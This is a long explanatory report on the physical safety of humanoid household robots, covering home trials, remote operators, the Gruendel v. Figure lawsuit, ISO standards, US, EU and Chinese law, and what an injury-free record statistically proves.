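The evidence that friendly looks draw people closer is mostly indirect. Fauna's own pictures show Sprout giving a high five and a child's hand squeezing it. People form attachments even to robots without faces. Banino (2026) notes in *The AI experts behind this adorable robot say it's not a pet* that some owners name their robot vacuum cleaners, decorate them and mourn them when they break. But the boy in Xinjiang leaned in close to a kicking Unitree G1, which wasn't designed to be cuddly. Children may approach any robot that moves, and it is unclear how much a friendly face adds. None of the experiments described here tested young children.

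There is slightly better evidence that expressive robots make adults less wary. In a University College London study described on Robohub, a humanoid helped people make an omelette. A more expressive robot was likely to earn more trust even if it made mistakes, and some users might lie to it to avoid hurting its feelings. Such lies could also be a problem for developers who rely on owners to report what went wrong.

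Supporters of approachable design can reply that people who can tell what a robot is about to do will stay out of its way, and that calm people are less likely to make sudden movements. Wen's collection of humanoid accidents offers some support. Robots that startled someone had typically moved abruptly or restarted unexpectedly, and 15 per cent of all the warning signs were things people did, such as suddenly reaching in. Clear signals might have prevented some of these events, but probably not many of the falls. In *Do as I say*, Bartneck and Mubin also found that participants in a 23-person experiment were more patient with a predictable robot. But neither study shows that lights or eyebrows prevent injuries.

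The objection and the reply are about different properties. Seeming harmless draws people closer, while readability helps them keep clear. A robot can be readable without being cute, for example by pausing before it moves, turning its head first and lighting up the side it is about to step towards. The safest choice is probably to make every robot readable and to make it look about as harmless as it is. That would justify much of Sprout's charm around standing children, but a 60 kg humanoid should look like something to keep away from.

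A developer could cheaply test the effect on children with two robots that are identical except that one has an expressive head and the other a plain one. Both would have their motors off and their bodies braced. Filming how close children come to each robot, and for how long, would give a first estimate of how much the expressive head increases their exposure.

### Patience is not consent to injury

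People's ratings of mistakes are a poor guide to danger. Rossi and colleagues asked 50 people to rate 20 possible errors by a home robot from 1 (small) to 7 (big). These are some of the averages:

| Error | Rating |
|---|---|
| Puts your phone in the toaster | 6.2 |
| Tells a visitor your private information | 6.1 |
| Forgets to turn off the cooker | 5.6 |
| Puts leftover food in the washing machine | 5.6 |
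| Brings you a dishwasher tablet instead of paracetamol | 5.3 |
| Burns your T-shirt while ironing | 4.4 |
| Knocks over a beautiful vase | 3.9 |
| Changes the channel during your favourite show | 3.0 |

The dishwasher tablet could badly injure someone who swallowed it, yet people rated that mistake as less serious than leftovers in the washing machine. Perhaps they assumed they would notice the mistake. A person with dementia might not, and neither would a toddler who found the tablet on the table.

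Severe errors did reduce trust in a second study by the same group. The group analysed the answers of 154 people who had read an interactive story about living with a robot called Jace, which ended with a fire in the kitchen. Most people didn't trust Jace to deal with the fire if it had made severe errors both early and late in the story, but most chose to fight the fire alongside it if it had made only trivial ones. These choices were hypothetical, and people behaved very differently in Georgia Tech's mock fire, where they could see smoke and hear an alarm.

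It is also unclear whether a humorous apology makes people more forgiving of a robot's serious mistake. Kim, Cha and Jo (2026) describe an experiment designed to test this in *Toward Study on the Effects of Robot's Humorous Apology*, but have no results yet. They expect a joke to help after a minor error, and to help less or even backfire after a severe one.

Developers can reasonably use owners' tolerance to decide how many badly folded towels are acceptable, because the owner is the one affected and can refold the towel or return the robot. An injury may be permanent, and the person who gets hurt may be a child or a visitor who never agreed to the risk. So a developer can't use high satisfaction scores to argue that a certain number of injuries is acceptable.

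People who are patient with a robot's mistakes may also be less likely to report them. If a robot bumps a toddler's shoulder and the family laughs it off, the developer may never hear about a fault that could later cause a worse collision. The robot should therefore record every unplanned contact, whether or not anyone complains.

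## Trials in real homes

Developers test unfinished robots in homes because homes produce situations that nobody would think to stage in a laboratory. During a trial, a household lives with a robot that operates under limits and supervision. The developer learns how the robot fails and collects recordings for training the next version. The household gets some help from the robot, but often has to assist it and accepts some risk of injury.

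### Why laboratories miss rare failures

Engineers can scatter toys on a laboratory floor, but they are unlikely to think of a balloon drifting in front of the camera or a toddler pushing a sandwich into the robot's elbow. As a rough illustration, suppose there are 10,000 kinds of odd situation, each occurring in any given home about once in 10,000 days. A robot in one home would meet about one a day, and 1 per cent of the kinds in 100 days. In the same time, a hundred robots in separate homes would meet 63 per cent, and a thousand would meet nearly all.

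Some real situations are rarer than others, so a real trial would keep turning up new ones for much longer than if all were equally rare. A laboratory probably turns up fewer new situations than even a single home, because the same few people arrange the same few rooms.

A home trial reveals these situations by letting them happen, and some of them are dangerous. A towel dropped on the floor is an acceptable result, but risking an injury is much harder to defend when a developer could have learned the same thing by testing with a crash-test dummy.

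### How a mistake becomes training data

A policy trained only on demonstrations has mostly seen people do a chore well. Once it makes a mistake, it is in a situation that its training data barely covers, so it is likely to make another. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. If the policy errs with probability ε at each step while it is still on the demonstrated route, then over T steps it can make up to about

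εT²

mistakes in the worst case. For Figure's dishwasher load of 61 actions and an ε of 1 per cent, that is 37 mistakes.

Their remedy is to let the policy run, have an expert show what it should have done in the situations it reached, and retrain it on those actions. The number of mistakes then grows roughly in proportion to εT, which is only 0.6 for the dishwasher. This holds if the expert can recover quickly from any single mistake, which isn't possible in the worst accidents, such as dropping a pan of boiling water.

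In a home, the expert is often a remote operator. If the robot is loading a wine glass into a dishwasher, the loop might go like this:

1. The policy moves the glass towards the rack while the robot records video, joint angles and motor commands.
2. The operator sees that the stem is about to catch on a plate. (In some systems the robot can also ask for help.)
3. The operator takes over. The software has to match the robot's arm to the operator's hand gradually, or the arm will jerk.
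4. The operator backs the glass off, turns it, sets it down and returns control to the policy.
5. Engineers label the recording. The seconds before the takeover show what to avoid, and the seconds after it show how to recover. If they mix these up, they teach the robot to repeat the mistake.
6. They retrain the model, check that it can still do its older chores, and send the update to the robots.

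There is good evidence that a loop of this kind works. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence, the company whose robots tidied unfamiliar bedrooms, presented Recap, a method that trains a policy on human corrections and the robot's own successes and failures. It roughly halved the failure rate on some of the hardest tasks. That is a big gain, but Figure's robots failed at 44 per cent of chores, and it would take nine halvings in a row to bring that rate below 0.1 per cent.

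If each robot in a fleet of 10,000 worked three hours a day and needed one takeover an hour, operators would record 30,000 corrections a day. Almost all would concern towels, plates and door handles. A near miss with a child might appear once, and it would hardly affect the model unless engineers found it and gave it extra weight.

A near miss may not be labeled as a mistake in the data. If a robot carries a knife past a child's face and puts it in the drawer, and no one steps in, the recording will probably count as a success. Retraining on it would make the robot more likely to do it again. Engineers therefore have to label close approaches as mistakes even when the robot finishes the chore.

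### What a remote operator can and can't prevent

An operator is most useful against mistakes that take several seconds or minutes to hurt anyone. The safety layers inside Fauna's robot Sprout would not stop it from serving drain cleaner as juice, but a person who can see the label would. An operator can also notice a pan too close to the edge of a worktop or a cooker left on.

Blows and falls happen too quickly for a remote operator to prevent. Video might take 0.15 seconds to reach the operator, who needs perhaps 0.65 seconds to react, and the command might take another 0.1 seconds to get back, for a total of 0.9 seconds. NEO walks at about 1.4 m/s, according to the maker's data listed in *1X NEO Review (2026)* (Mchunu, 2026), so it would cover nearly 1.3 m before it began to stop. If it were toppling from a 3-degree lean, it would reach about 22 degrees in that time and hit the floor half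 a second later.

The connection can also fail. A link that works 99.9 per cent of the time is down for an average of 3.6 seconds an hour, and a single long outage could leave the robot unsupervised in the middle of a chore. Ding and colleagues found that a Unitree G1 came to a stable stand after they broke its wireless safety link, but a home robot may be holding a full kettle. It would have to put the kettle down without help, so its policy must be good enough to do the most dangerous part of the job unsupervised.

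Attention is perhaps the worst limit on human supervision. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like dial for small irregularities, and they missed more of them after the first half-hour. Watching a robot fold towels is a similar job, and it gets duller as the robot improves. If a robot makes ten dangerous mistakes an hour and an alert operator misses 5 per cent of them, one gets through every two hours. If a better policy makes one such mistake every 100 hours, but the operator is now bored and misses half, one gets through every 200 hours. The household is a hundred times safer, although the policy improved a thousandfold.

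Companies can cut costs by giving each operator more robots. NEO's subscription is $499 a month, which would buy about 33 hours of an operator's time at a hypothetical wage of $15 an hour. That is a little over an hour a day, with nothing left to pay for the robot. Sharing an operator among five robots cuts the labour cost per robot to a fifth. But if each robot needs hands-on help 5 per cent of the time, the operator will already be busy with another robot about 19 per cent of the time when one runs into trouble.

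Campbell (2026), in *Fired Tesla manager says Full Self-Driving cars were 'rolling hazards'*, reports on a lawsuit that accuses Tesla of overextending the safety operators who oversee its robotaxis. This is an allegation by a dismissed manager, but home-robot companies will also be tempted to overextend their operators. They could reduce suspicion by publishing how many robots each operator supervises.

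### Four programmes

The companies and researchers running home trials have made quite different choices about who lives with the robot and who controls it:

| Robot | Homes | Who controls it | Dangerous objects | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEO (1X) | 1X staff first, then paying customers | Policy, with 1X operators for chores it hasn't learned | Nothing very heavy, hot or sharp, according to 1X's chief executive | No announced delivery to a paying customer |
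| Memo (Sunday) | 50 households planned | Policy | No published list | No published results |
| Figure 03 (Figure) | 30 rented homes | Policy, with staff ready to step in | Test used toys, towels and bedding | Not yet on sale to households |
| Stretch (Hello Robot) | Homes of disabled users in research studies | Mostly the user | Depends on the study | Published studies; robot on sale |

None of the four makers appears to have published a minimum age for children near the robot or how far away children must stay. This is surprising, given how much detail they publish about the robots' hands and batteries.

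A NEO customer pays a $200 deposit and then either $20,000 outright or a monthly subscription. In July, Mielnik (2026) reported in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód* that NEO would reach American homes at the end of 2026, and that operators would control it at first, which had raised doubts about privacy. In October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) announced in its headline that humanoids had finally arrived in people's flats, but with one awkward detail. An operator in a VR headset runs the robot. The headline was probably premature, because other coverage in October and November still described NEO as a pre-order or an upcoming product.

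NEO's safety and value both depend on how much of its work human operators do. When the journalist Joanna Stern tried NEO for the Wall Street Journal in October 2025, a person remotely controlled everything she saw it do. 1X said that owners would have to approve each remote session and could mark rooms as off limits, and that the software could blur people in the operator's view. Blurring protects privacy but may make it harder for the operator to see what a child is holding or which way the child is about to run.

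1X starts with its own staff, who understand the robot and can describe faults precisely. But they also know how to behave around a robot, so they will have fewer accidents than ordinary families. It also isn't easy for them to turn down a trial that their employer is keen on.

**Memo.** In November 2025, the company Sunday began taking applications from families for 50 numbered Memo robots, with close support. Fifty is a sensible size for a first trial because the company can phone every household each week and, if it finds a dangerous fault, collect all the robots in a few days. Memo is supposed to work without teleoperation in the customer's home, which is better for privacy but means that the family may be the only people able to catch a mistake. They therefore need clear instructions on when to step in.

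**Figure 03.** Adcock, Figure's chief executive, said in early 2025 that the company would begin "alpha testing" Figure 02, its previous robot, in homes later that year, according to All Global News' *Figure Robotics Alpha Testing Humanoid Robot in Homes*. Figure doesn't appear to have published results from such tests. In September 2026 it tested Figure 03 in homes it had rented, and the robot finished 56 per cent of its chores. Because the homes were rented for the test, the result is weak evidence of how the robot would perform while living with a family. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026) points out that no independent party has tested any of Figure's home demonstrations.

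In November 2026 Adcock said he hoped a Figure robot could do several hours of chores in any home within six months, though he wouldn't promise it. Consumers would get the robot only after Figure had proven it safe and reliable, and they would probably lease it. Until then, the people most exposed to the robots are Figure's own staff. Adcock says the company has well over a thousand robots on its campus and 700 to 800 staff.

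**Stretch.** In research with Hello Robot's wheeled robot, the person who needs help also controls the robot. *Independence in the Home* (Padmanabha, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) describes a seven-day study in the home of Henry Evans, who has quadriplegia and can't speak. He steered a Stretch with a head-worn motion sensor and used the robot for everyday tasks. With this arrangement, no stranger watches through the cameras, and the operator is in the home and knows who else is around.

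A one-week trial with one user can't show how often Stretch hurts people. Evans had also taken part in many earlier robot studies, so a new user might make more mistakes. Still, the study let him do things he otherwise couldn't do without another person, a benefit that trials of laundry robots rarely offer.

### Gruendel v. Figure AI

The most detailed public allegations about safety inside a humanoid robot company come from a lawsuit against Figure. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, claiming that Figure fired him for raising safety concerns. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports the filing, Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* summarises the complaint, and the blog post *‘Skull-Cracking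 Force’* adds dates and other details.

Gruendel had more than 20 years' experience in robot safety and started at Figure on 7 October 2024. He alleges that in his first week he found no formal safety procedures, no system for reporting incidents and no process for assessing risks. The only other person responsible for workers' safety was an outside contractor with experience in chip manufacturing. Adcock and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, approved his safety plan but told him they disliked written product requirements. He replied that this was abnormal in machinery safety.

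In early 2025, around the time Figure announced its home tests, Adcock asked Gruendel what it would take to put the robots in homes. Gruendel says that he wrote a second plan and called a meeting, but that Adcock skipped the meeting and then ignored a shorter version of the plan. He also alleges that Figure showed investors a thorough safety plan, which they liked, and later downgraded it. Gruendel warned executives that this "could be interpreted as fraudulent".

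In July 2025 Gruendel ran impact tests on Figure 02. He alleges that the robot moved at "super-human speed" and hit with twenty times the force at which people begin to feel pain. By his calculation, that was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. The next day, an executive praised his work and told him he was getting a $10,000 raise. Gruendel wrote to Adcock that the robot could cause severe permanent injury and, when he got no answer, told Edelberg to move staff away from the robots immediately.

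Gruendel alleges in the complaint that a robot malfunctioned and punched a stainless-steel refrigerator door, narrowly missing an employee standing next to the robot and leaving a gash about 6 mm deep in the door. He also alleges that a robot came within about 60 cm of kicking somebody in the head, and that Figure had no system for tracking near misses. He says the company first supported and then largely abandoned his effort to fit an emergency stop to protect staff, and that it dropped another safety feature because an engineer didn't like how it looked.

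Gruendel says Figure fired him on 2 September 2025 and gave "change in business direction" as the reason. His lawyer says the firing came only days after another written safety complaint (Ngo, 2025, *Engineer says he was fired*). Gruendel wants lost pay and damages, including punitive damages.

Figure denies the allegations. A spokesperson said the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., no trial had tested any of the claims by 6 December 2026. So there is no finding that Figure's robots are dangerous, that executives misled investors, or that the company punished Gruendel for his warnings.

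Some of the disputed points should be easy to settle from documents. Gruendel's test report would show what the robot hit, how fast it moved and which pain threshold he used. Without it, his two force claims are hard to reconcile. Twenty times the workplace limit for a brief blow to the chest is 5,600 N, while twice the force that broke an adult forehead in the German simulations is almost 14,000 N, and even twice the force that didn't break it is 7,000 N. He may have used a higher threshold or a weaker part of the skull. Comparing the safety plan from before and after the investors saw it would show whether Figure weakened it.

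Figure gave Gruendel a $10,000 raise and a good review about five weeks before firing him, which casts some doubt on its explanation. But performance reviews are often generous, and a company can change its mind. Figure's lawyers may cite a LinkedIn post from June 2025 in which Gruendel praised the company's "safety-forward approach". That post was about the battery, though, and people don't usually criticise their employer on LinkedIn.

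Families might not learn much even from a verdict. California law can protect an employee who reasonably believed that the company was breaking safety rules, even if the belief was wrong, so a jury could side with Gruendel without deciding that the robot was unsafe. It could also decide that Figure fired him for poor work, even if his warnings were correct. The tests were also on Figure 02, but the company now wants to put Figure 03, a lighter robot with soft coverings, into homes.

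If the allegation about near misses is true, however, it would undermine the main reason to test at all, because a company that keeps no record of a robot punching a refrigerator next to an employee exposes people to danger while learning very little.

### When is it right to experiment in a home?

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel argues that any technology with little operating experience is in effect an experiment on society. Nobody can know all its risks in advance, so he asks whether the experiment is acceptable. *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016) sets out sixteen conditions for judging this, including that there must be no other reasonable way to get the knowledge gained from the experiment.

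Home trials of chores are fairly easy to justify, since no laboratory has the variety of a few hundred kitchens. Home trials are not a justifiable way to learn what a walking robot does to a child when it falls on her, because a developer can drop the robot on a child dummy instead. Until makers publish such tests, a walking robot's time around toddlers is probably the least defensible part of any trial.

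#### Consent

Van de Poel's conditions require that people in an experiment know they are in one and can influence how it runs. An adult who orders NEO knows that it is unfinished and that an operator may look through its cameras. But nobody can tell buyers how often it falls, so even a careful buyer agrees to an unknown risk.

Other people in the home have agreed to less. A flatmate may dislike the robot but put up with it. A visitor may not know that the robot is there until it comes round the corner, or that a person elsewhere can see the room. Small children can't consent, and their parents' consent has limits. American rules for research on children generally let a parent accept more than a minor increase over minimal risk only if the child stands to benefit. Companies' product trials usually fall outside those rules, but the same reasoning applies, and small children benefit very little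 from a robot that does chores such as laundry.

Van de Poel also asks that vulnerable people either stay out of the experiment, get extra protection during it or particularly benefit from it. Henry Evans was more vulnerable than most people to a robot that malfunctioned, because he couldn't step out of its way, but he also had much more to gain and chose to take part. A ban on vulnerable participants would have excluded him, even though he was the person for whom the robot was most useful.

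A developer could at first accept only households without small children, and have families park the robot when visitors come unless the visitors say they don't mind it. This would make the early trials less informative about children. The developer could fill part of the gap with dummies, and later with supervised visits where the robot sits on the floor or moves only its arms.

#### Containment

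Containment means keeping any harm small and local. 1X's rule against heavy, hot and sharp objects does this, as do speed limits, closed doors and chores scheduled for when everyone is out. Of the company trials, Figure's are the best contained, since they take place in rented homes where the robots could injure only staff.

Containment prevents the developer from learning some of what they want to know. A robot that works only in an empty flat will never meet a child who grabs its leg, so the developer has to lift the limits eventually. It seems sensible to lift the limits on objects before the ones on people. For example, the robot could carry warm soup in an empty kitchen, where a mistake would only waste the soup and damage the floor, before it carries towels through a room with a baby on the rug.

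#### Gradual scaling

If a company goes from 100 robots to 10,000 without making them safer, it should expect a hundred times as many injuries. To keep the number of injuries constant, it would have to make each robot a hundred times safer. Van de Poel wants developers to scale up deliberately, learning from each stage before they begin the next.

The 10,000 early orders for NEO put pressure on 1X to skip trial stages, because customers who have waited a year for delivery will be unhappy if 1X tests the robot in staff homes for six more months.

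Software updates need their own staged release, because an update can change every robot at once. Suppose a new policy has a fault that makes an arm swing out once in 100 working hours. If 10,000 robots receive it overnight and each works three hours the next day, there will be about 300 swings that day. If only 100 robots receive it first, there will be about three, and the company has a fair chance of noticing them and withdrawing the update. Phone makers already release software this way, and the case for it is much stronger when the software moves a 30 kg robot.

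#### The right to stop

Anyone in the room should be able to stop the robot. Simply cutting the power isn't suitable for a two-legged robot, so the household needs a spoken command, such as "sit down and switch off", that works offline and for guests as well as the owner.

People must also be able to leave the trial. Somebody who has paid $20,000 for a robot has a strong reason to put up with behaviour that would make a volunteer send it back. A subscription or lease is better if the customer can cancel without a penalty. It would be better still if the company paid its first testers, as researchers often do, or at least lent them the robot.

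The company also has to be willing to stop the trial. It could decide in advance, for example, that if a robot falls within 2 m of a child, every robot with the same software is switched off until engineers have explained the fall. None of the companies appears to have published such a rule. Without one, executives with delivery dates to meet make the decision, advised by safety staff they can dismiss. Gruendel's allegations remain unproven, but a company could avoid the same dispute by giving someone outside it the incident records and the authority to halt the trial.

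## Standards, law and proof that the risk is low enough

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) issues most of the rules that robot makers certify against, but none of its published standards explains how to test whether a two-legged robot is safe around a family. A maker can still get safety certificates for such a robot, though it has to decide largely for itself how low the risk should be and how to prove that the risk is that low.

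### What a maker can certify against

ISO 13482 is the closest standard for household robots. It covers personal care robots, including those that fetch and carry things. The edition in force dates from 2014 and requires makers to minimise falling and overturning caused by failures or foreseeable misuse. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) points out that it relies on two wheelchair standards for the details. Those standards don't cover machines that balance themselves or move their feet to stay upright.

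A new edition, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, will also cover commercial robots and has more on physical contact and the reliability of protective systems. ISO put a draft to the vote in August 2024 and registered the final text for approval in July 2025, but approval was still pending in June 2026.

Industrial robots have ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. The standard fits homes badly because it was written for workplaces that keep the public out. ISO also acknowledges that the standard doesn't address the risks of a robot that moves around. The second part of the standard is for the integrator, the firm that installs a robot for a particular job and checks the finished installation. A home has no integrator to check the robot when the owner moves the furniture or gives it a new chore.

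A committee is drafting ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, which covers robots that fall over without power. The draft was at the committee stage in June 2026, with several rounds of review to go. It excludes household robots and refers their makers to ISO 13482, which has almost nothing on balancing.

A maker could borrow requirements from both, but Prather and Keller warn that safety standards "must not be used à la carte". The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction a person fully controls. A later household version that kept this exclusion might not apply to a robot while a remote operator is steering it.

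| Standard | What it covers | Status | Main gap for a two-legged home robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 13482:2014 | Personal care robots | In force | No tests for self-balancing robots |
| ISO 13482, new edition | Personal and commercial service robots | Final draft, June 2026 | Not yet published |
| ISO 10218:2025 | Industrial robots and their installation | In force | Workplaces only |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must balance | Committee draft, June 2026 | Excludes homes |

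Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) describes a guide's review of five ISO texts for humanoids and legged robots, none of which had come out at the time of writing.

In September 2026 the German testing company TÜV Rheinland certified the A3 Ultra, a humanoid from the Chinese company AGIBOT. According to China Money Network's *TÜV Rheinland Certifies Multiple Robot Products at IFA 2026* (2026), the certificates cover Europe's radio equipment rules and electrical, mechanical and functional safety. They are worth having, since a robot with bad wiring can burn a house down. But a parent can't tell from the word "certified" on the box whether anyone tested what happens when the robot falls on a child.

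### What the IEEE study group found

Prather and Keller's report comes from a study group at IEEE, the engineers' professional association. The group spent 18 months looking for gaps in the rules. In *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, Prather presents the result as a roadmap, not a new standard.

The group concluded that nearly all robot safety standards assume a base that is fixed or stays upright without active balancing. Balancing robots can't meet a requirement to eliminate the hazard of falling, so a maker can only reduce the risk and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. There is no agreed way to measure the remaining risk, and no published standard contains a stability test for humanoids.

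The group therefore sketched six kinds of test. A robot would have to stay upright while someone pushes it, walk over slopes and obstacles, carry loads, handle objects, fall on purpose, and keep its balance while touching a person. Prather and Keller concede that passing these tests wouldn't prove that the robot is safe during other tasks, because there are far more combinations of task, floor and disturbance than anyone could test.

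One example of a protective zone has a radius equal to the robot's height and stretches in the direction the robot is moving. When somebody enters, the robot plants both feet and stands almost still, ideally in a position where it would fall away from the person if it lost power. For NEO the radius would be 1.68 m, so in a small kitchen the robot would spend much of its time standing still.

The group's assessment of homes is less convincing. Its list of top risks for general-purpose home assistants covers privacy, cybersecurity, overreliance and the limits of robots in cluttered rooms, but not falls. Yet according to the same report, a failed humanoid weighing over 60 kg could trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person underneath it. This risk should top the list for any home with small children.

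### How a risk assessment works

Under ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery, a maker first defines the machine's limits: what it is for, where it works, who will be nearby and how people might foreseeably misuse it. For a home robot, foreseeable misuse includes a toddler hanging on its arm. The maker then lists the hazards and estimates the risk of each.

If a risk is too high, the maker should first change the design, for instance by making the robot lighter. Protective devices come next, and warnings in the manual come last. After each change the maker estimates the risk again, because a protective device can create a new hazard, as when a stop button makes the robot fall.

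Makers can use another standard, ISO 13849-1, to decide how reliable a protective system has to be. The required level depends on whether the injury could be serious, whether people are often exposed, and whether they would have little chance of avoiding it. All three are true for a robot that could fall on a toddler, so its protective system must meet the strictest level, PL e. This means less than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours on average, or less than one in 10,000 robot-years if the robot works 1,000 hours a year. The most critical functions of industrial robots typically need only PL d, which allows up to ten times as many dangerous failures.

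This process assumes that the maker can specify what the machine will do. A welding robot follows a fixed path, so an engineer can mark the area its arm will sweep and look up how often its switches break. A learned policy has no fixed list of movements, and the next update may change what it does.

A policy's mistakes differ from the failures of worn-out parts. A policy that mistakes a crawling baby for a cushion in evening light will probably do so again the next evening, and an hourly failure rate for the hardware doesn't include such mistakes. Prather and Keller recommend measuring how often a behaviour succeeds under stated conditions and borrowing from ISO 21448, a car standard for dangerous behaviour that occurs without any malfunction.

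A maker can avoid part of the problem by placing simple limits on the policy, as Fauna does with Sprout, and basing the assessment on those limits. This helps little with balance, because a limit that interrupts the balancing policy at the wrong moment could make the robot fall.

### What the law demands

| | Before sale | After an injury |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No government approval of the robot's safety; the maker must meet any specific federal rule | Report to the safety regulator; possible recall; lawsuits under state law |
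| European Union | Risk assessment, technical file and CE marking; an independent check in some cases | Report to the authorities; possible recall; liability without proof of negligence |
| China | First humanoid standards from April 2027; mandatory safety standards only proposed | Producer liable for defects and obliged to act on those it discovers |

#### United States

There appears to be no federal safety rule specifically for humanoids, so a 1.7 m robot can go on sale without passing stability tests like those required for chests of drawers. Since 2023, most chests at least 69 cm tall have had to pass tests that simulate children weighing up to 27 kg.

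The Consumer Product Safety Act requires a company to report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably points to a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or to an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The company may investigate first, normally for up to ten working days. No injury is required, so a near miss with a child could be enough. A family that sues will usually have to show that the robot was defective and that the defect caused the injury, even though the maker holds most of the recordings.

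The US government restricts foreign robots, but mainly for national security. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission put foreign-made advanced robots on its list of unacceptable risks, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Les restrictions de la FCC sur les robots* (2026). New models can't get the authorisation they generally need to be sold. The measure is narrower than the headline of AFP's *US government bans humanoid robots manufactured abroad* (2026) suggests, and it doesn't address the risk of a US-made robot falling on someone.

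#### European Union

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027. Delays to the AI Act don't postpone it, as Le Fil Robotique notes. A maker must assess the risks, meet a list of essential requirements, keep a technical file and sign a declaration before adding the CE mark. Most makers can do this without outside approval, but an independent body must check any safety function that relies on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour".

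A learned balancing policy could well be such a function. Makers may argue that a network that stays fixed between updates isn't self-evolving, but it is unclear whether that argument would succeed.

Two of the essential requirements are hard for legged robots to meet. Machinery must be stable enough not to fall over, and a loss of power must not create a hazardous situation. If the state of the art makes a requirement impossible to meet, the regulation allows a design that comes as close as possible. A regulator could object that a home robot can stay upright without power, as wheeled robots such as Memo do.

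The regulation also requires that machines whose software makes safety-related decisions be able to record data on those decisions. The maker must keep the data for a year. Logs of safety software versions must remain available for five years.

The EU's Machinery Regulation excludes household appliances that come under its electrical or radio equipment laws, so a maker might claim that a laundry robot is an appliance and therefore exempt. The Serbian standards institute ISS lists the new ISO 13482 under the Machinery Regulation, which suggests that standards bodies see these robots as machinery. In either case, the General Product Safety Regulation requires makers to report deaths and serious injuries without undue delay.

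The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products that enter the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to put it into national law. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not negligence. Three of its provisions matter especially for robots:

- Software counts as a product. A maker is liable for a defect that its own update introduces, and can be liable for failing to supply a safety update.
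- A court can order the maker to disclose evidence. If the maker refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective.
- The court also presumes a defect if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.

A family whose robot collapsed on a child while crossing an empty floor would therefore have a fairly strong case. The directive also gives makers a reason to keep good records, since missing logs may hurt their case in court. But compensation comes only after an injury, and a start-up with little money may not be able to pay many claims.

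#### China

China's first six national standards for humanoids take effect on 1 April 2027. 金融界's *越疆参与起草两项人形机器人国家标准，首批6项已发布并将于2027年4月1日起实施* (2026) notes that the ones on motion control and handling objects are voluntary. According to 北京日报's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), they recommend a top speed of 0.5 m/s near people. They also call for a robot to update its posture estimate at least 200 times a second, and to grasp rigid objects successfully at least 90 per cent of the time and fragile ones 85 per cent of the time.

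Most of these numbers measure whether the robot works. A robot that meets the standard for fragile objects may still fail with about one glass in seven. The speed recommendation, which the newspaper calls a safety red line, should make collisions milder when the robot is walking. It does little about falls, because a toppling robot gets nearly all its speed from gravity.

Binding rules may follow. China's industry ministry (工业和信息化部) published *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* on 2 December 2026, asking for comments by 9 December on plans for nine mandatory standards. At least three concern humanoids, covering electrical safety, mechanical safety and ethical design. Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026) reports that the ethics standard would make robots keep reminding people that they are robots, require consent before intimate contact and give each machine a tamper-proof identity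 code. The mechanical standard matters most for falls, but the plan only proposes drafting it.

An identity code could help establish who is responsible after an accident. In 经济参考报's *加速产业规模化 具身智能标准持续完善* (2026), a standards official warns that makers, operators and software suppliers may blame one another, with no records to show who is responsible. China's Civil Code makes producers liable for harm caused by defects and requires them to stop sales, warn users or recall a product if they discover a defect later.

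### What an injury-free record proves

Suppose a maker's robots have run for n robot-years without seriously injuring anyone. If the true rate is r injuries per robot-year, and injuries happen independently, the chance of such a clean record is

e^(−rn)

Setting this to 5 per cent gives

r = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

The 95 per cent upper limit on the injury rate is 3/n, because a higher true rate would have given more than a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one injury. For scale, Counterpoint Research estimates that makers shipped over 38,000 humanoids of all kinds in the first nine months of 2026, according to HumanoidMegaHub.

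| Robot-years without a serious injury | For example | Yearly rates it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Sunday's 50 planned households, for one year | Above 6 in 100 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 robots for one year | Above 3 in 1,000 |
| 10,000 | NEO's first five days of orders, in use for one year | Above 3 in 10,000 |
| 38,000 | All those humanoids, in use for one year | Above 8 in 100,000 |
| 300,000 | 100,000 robots for three years | Above 1 in 100,000 |

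The actual danger may be far below the upper limit. A robot that has run for 1,000 robot-years without seriously injuring anyone may be extremely safe, but that record is too short to rule out a rate of one serious injury per 400 homes each year.

Proving a low rate is even harder than the table suggests, because a robot that is safe enough can still injure someone during testing. A robot that injures an average of 1 person per 100,000 robot-years would be expected to injure three in 300,000, and would have a 5 per cent chance of injuring no one. To have an 80 per cent chance of injuring no one, it would have to be about 13 times safer than the target. A single injury raises the robot-years needed from 300,000 to about 474,000, and a second raises them to about 630,000.

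### Why real records prove less

The formula assumes that the robot stays the same. If a maker updates 10,000 robots every month, each version gets only about 833 robot-years of use, which is enough to rule out rates above 3.6 in 1,000. Some of the earlier data should still count, since an update to towel folding shouldn't affect the knees. But the maker would have to show that the new version walks and reacts like the old one, which is difficult with a single large policy.

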